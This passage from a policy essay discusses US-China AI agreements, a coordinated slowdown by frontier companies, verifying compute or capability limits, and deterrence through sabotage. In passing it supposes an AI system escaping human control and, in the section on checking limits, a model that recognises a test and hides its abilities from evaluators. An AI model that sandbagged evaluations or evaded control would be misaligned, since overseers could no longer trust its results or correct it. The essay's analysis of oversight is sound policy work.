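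The published terms don't limit how powerful a model may be or how quickly either country may improve it, and they give neither country a right to inspect the other's laboratories. The dispute over chips also continues, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

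These agreements do not shrink the prize, so they do little to slow a government that expects to win and thinks haste is safe. They could still help a government that hurries out of fear. A working communication channel might have corrected the Allies' mistaken belief in a German bomb. If an AI system escaped control in one country, its government could also use the channel to tell its rival, which would give each more reason to expect the other to slow down. But a government that did not trust its rival might dismiss the message as a trick.

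Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but won't take aggressive action together because they value AI too much as a means of competing (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

### Slowing the frontier

Companies could also slow down together without waiting for an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for this in September, partly because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He expected progress to seem fast even after a slowdown.

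Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if those projects overtook American ones, they would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he thinks, they could put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

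Under the condition, the size of the American lead limits how much, and for how long, American companies can slow down. If they worked at three quarters of their present speed and Chinese companies did not slow down, a seven-month lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear after 28 months. At half speed, it would last 14 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depended on American models for some of their progress, because an American slowdown would then slow them too.

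Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has not shown why a Chinese lead in AI would bring military domination. A country that leads in solving mathematics problems can still lag in building drones, which also require factories, minerals, energy and trained people. This is a fair objection to treating benchmark scores as a measure of power. The objection would be weaker if AI became able to design weapons and run factories much better than people.

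Bauschard's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei warns that powerful AI might escape human control, but assumes when he discusses China that the same systems would obey whichever government owned them. If the systems did not obey, a victory by either country could end in the same disaster. Amodei could reply that American companies are more careful, but that would be another example of the saviour premium.

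OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a firmer position than Amodei's condition implies. He said that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and ABC News reports that he also slowed his company's AI development. His statement does not define recklessness, so it is less precise than a limit based on the American lead.

Amodei's follow-up in November proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz counts five: risk assessments; testing and auditing; evaluators inside companies with employee-level access; a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors; and controlling the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Several resemble parts of the SAFE AI Act. In a voluntary slowdown, one company's refusal to join could make the others give up. A law based on these principles would solve that problem.

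### Checking a limit

A company or country will keep to a limit only if it expects its rivals to do the same. Imperfect inspections can be enough to create that expectation. In the RAND example with a shared loss of 1, each country gets 6 if both are careful and 5 if both hurry, while a country that hurries alone gets 7. Suppose an inspector has a chance q of catching a cheat early enough for the rival to speed up as well. Cheating then yields 7 − 2q on average, which is less than the 6 from mutual care if q is above one half.

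Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because large data centres are difficult to hide. An inspector could count the chips, or fit them with devices that record how much work they do, without seeing the model. A government might accept such an inspection by a rival even if it would never let the rival examine its best system.

But a limit on the computing power used to train each model could miss much of the progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Public estimates of these figures were usually too high, so an inspector relying on them would have misjudged the most important models.

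Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continued, a developer limited to 10²⁶ operations could build a system a year from now that would take 6 × 10²⁶ today, and in two years one that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ today. To keep capabilities from rising, the regulator would have to cut the limit to a sixth every year. It would also have to know how fast secret algorithms were improving.

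Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it to test new ideas. A limit on all of a company's computing would therefore slow the search for better algorithms, while a limit on a single training run might not. The wider limit would have much greater drawbacks, because it would also restrict the computing that serves customers and supports safety research.

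A regulator could instead measure what models can do. This would detect progress from any source, but it requires access to unreleased models, and a model that recognised a test might hide its abilities. Evaluators who worked inside a company could see experiments and internal results as well as test scores, and could notice if the company was secretly using a powerful model for research. American companies might accept such evaluators from their own government, but China and the United States would find it far harder to admit each other's evaluators.

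Tan recommends combining monitoring on chips, independent safety audits and rules that require developers to be able to interpret their models. Liability also depends on such checks, since a developer can lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate only if somebody can check its system. Because monitoring can also provoke whoever is behind to rush at the last minute, Tan would combine it with sharing the prize.

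### Threatening sabotage

Governments that cannot agree on inspections might try to deter each other instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could bomb data centres as a last resort. A state that expected this would have less reason to try.

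Sabotage by rivals makes hurrying less likely to succeed, and it requires neither a treaty nor trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states are already roughly in a position to deter each other this way, because a large AI project has many weak points. They want governments to make the situation more stable by stating how they would respond, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of their work.

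The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a state that values dominance highly. Suppose dominance is worth ten times what a state would lose if its project were sabotaged. Trying for dominance is then worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 91% chance of stopping the project. A cyberattack can fail, and a developer can keep copies of its model in several places. If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, as Kaplan reports, destroying one data centre might cause only a short delay.

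Countries would also struggle to tell when ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. The three frontier American companies all hope to automate AI research, and each new model brings them a little closer. A country that attacked too early might start a war over a harmless project, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem because a country can wait until missiles have been launched and still retaliate. Sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, which gives countries a reason to act on suspicion.

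The target might not treat an attack on its data centres as a limited act. Thousands of people may work near them, and hospitals and banks may depend on the same computers. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that this danger exists whether or not anyone makes sabotage a strategy, and that clear warnings are safer than surprise. But a government that expected sabotage could respond by hiding its project and trying to finish sooner.
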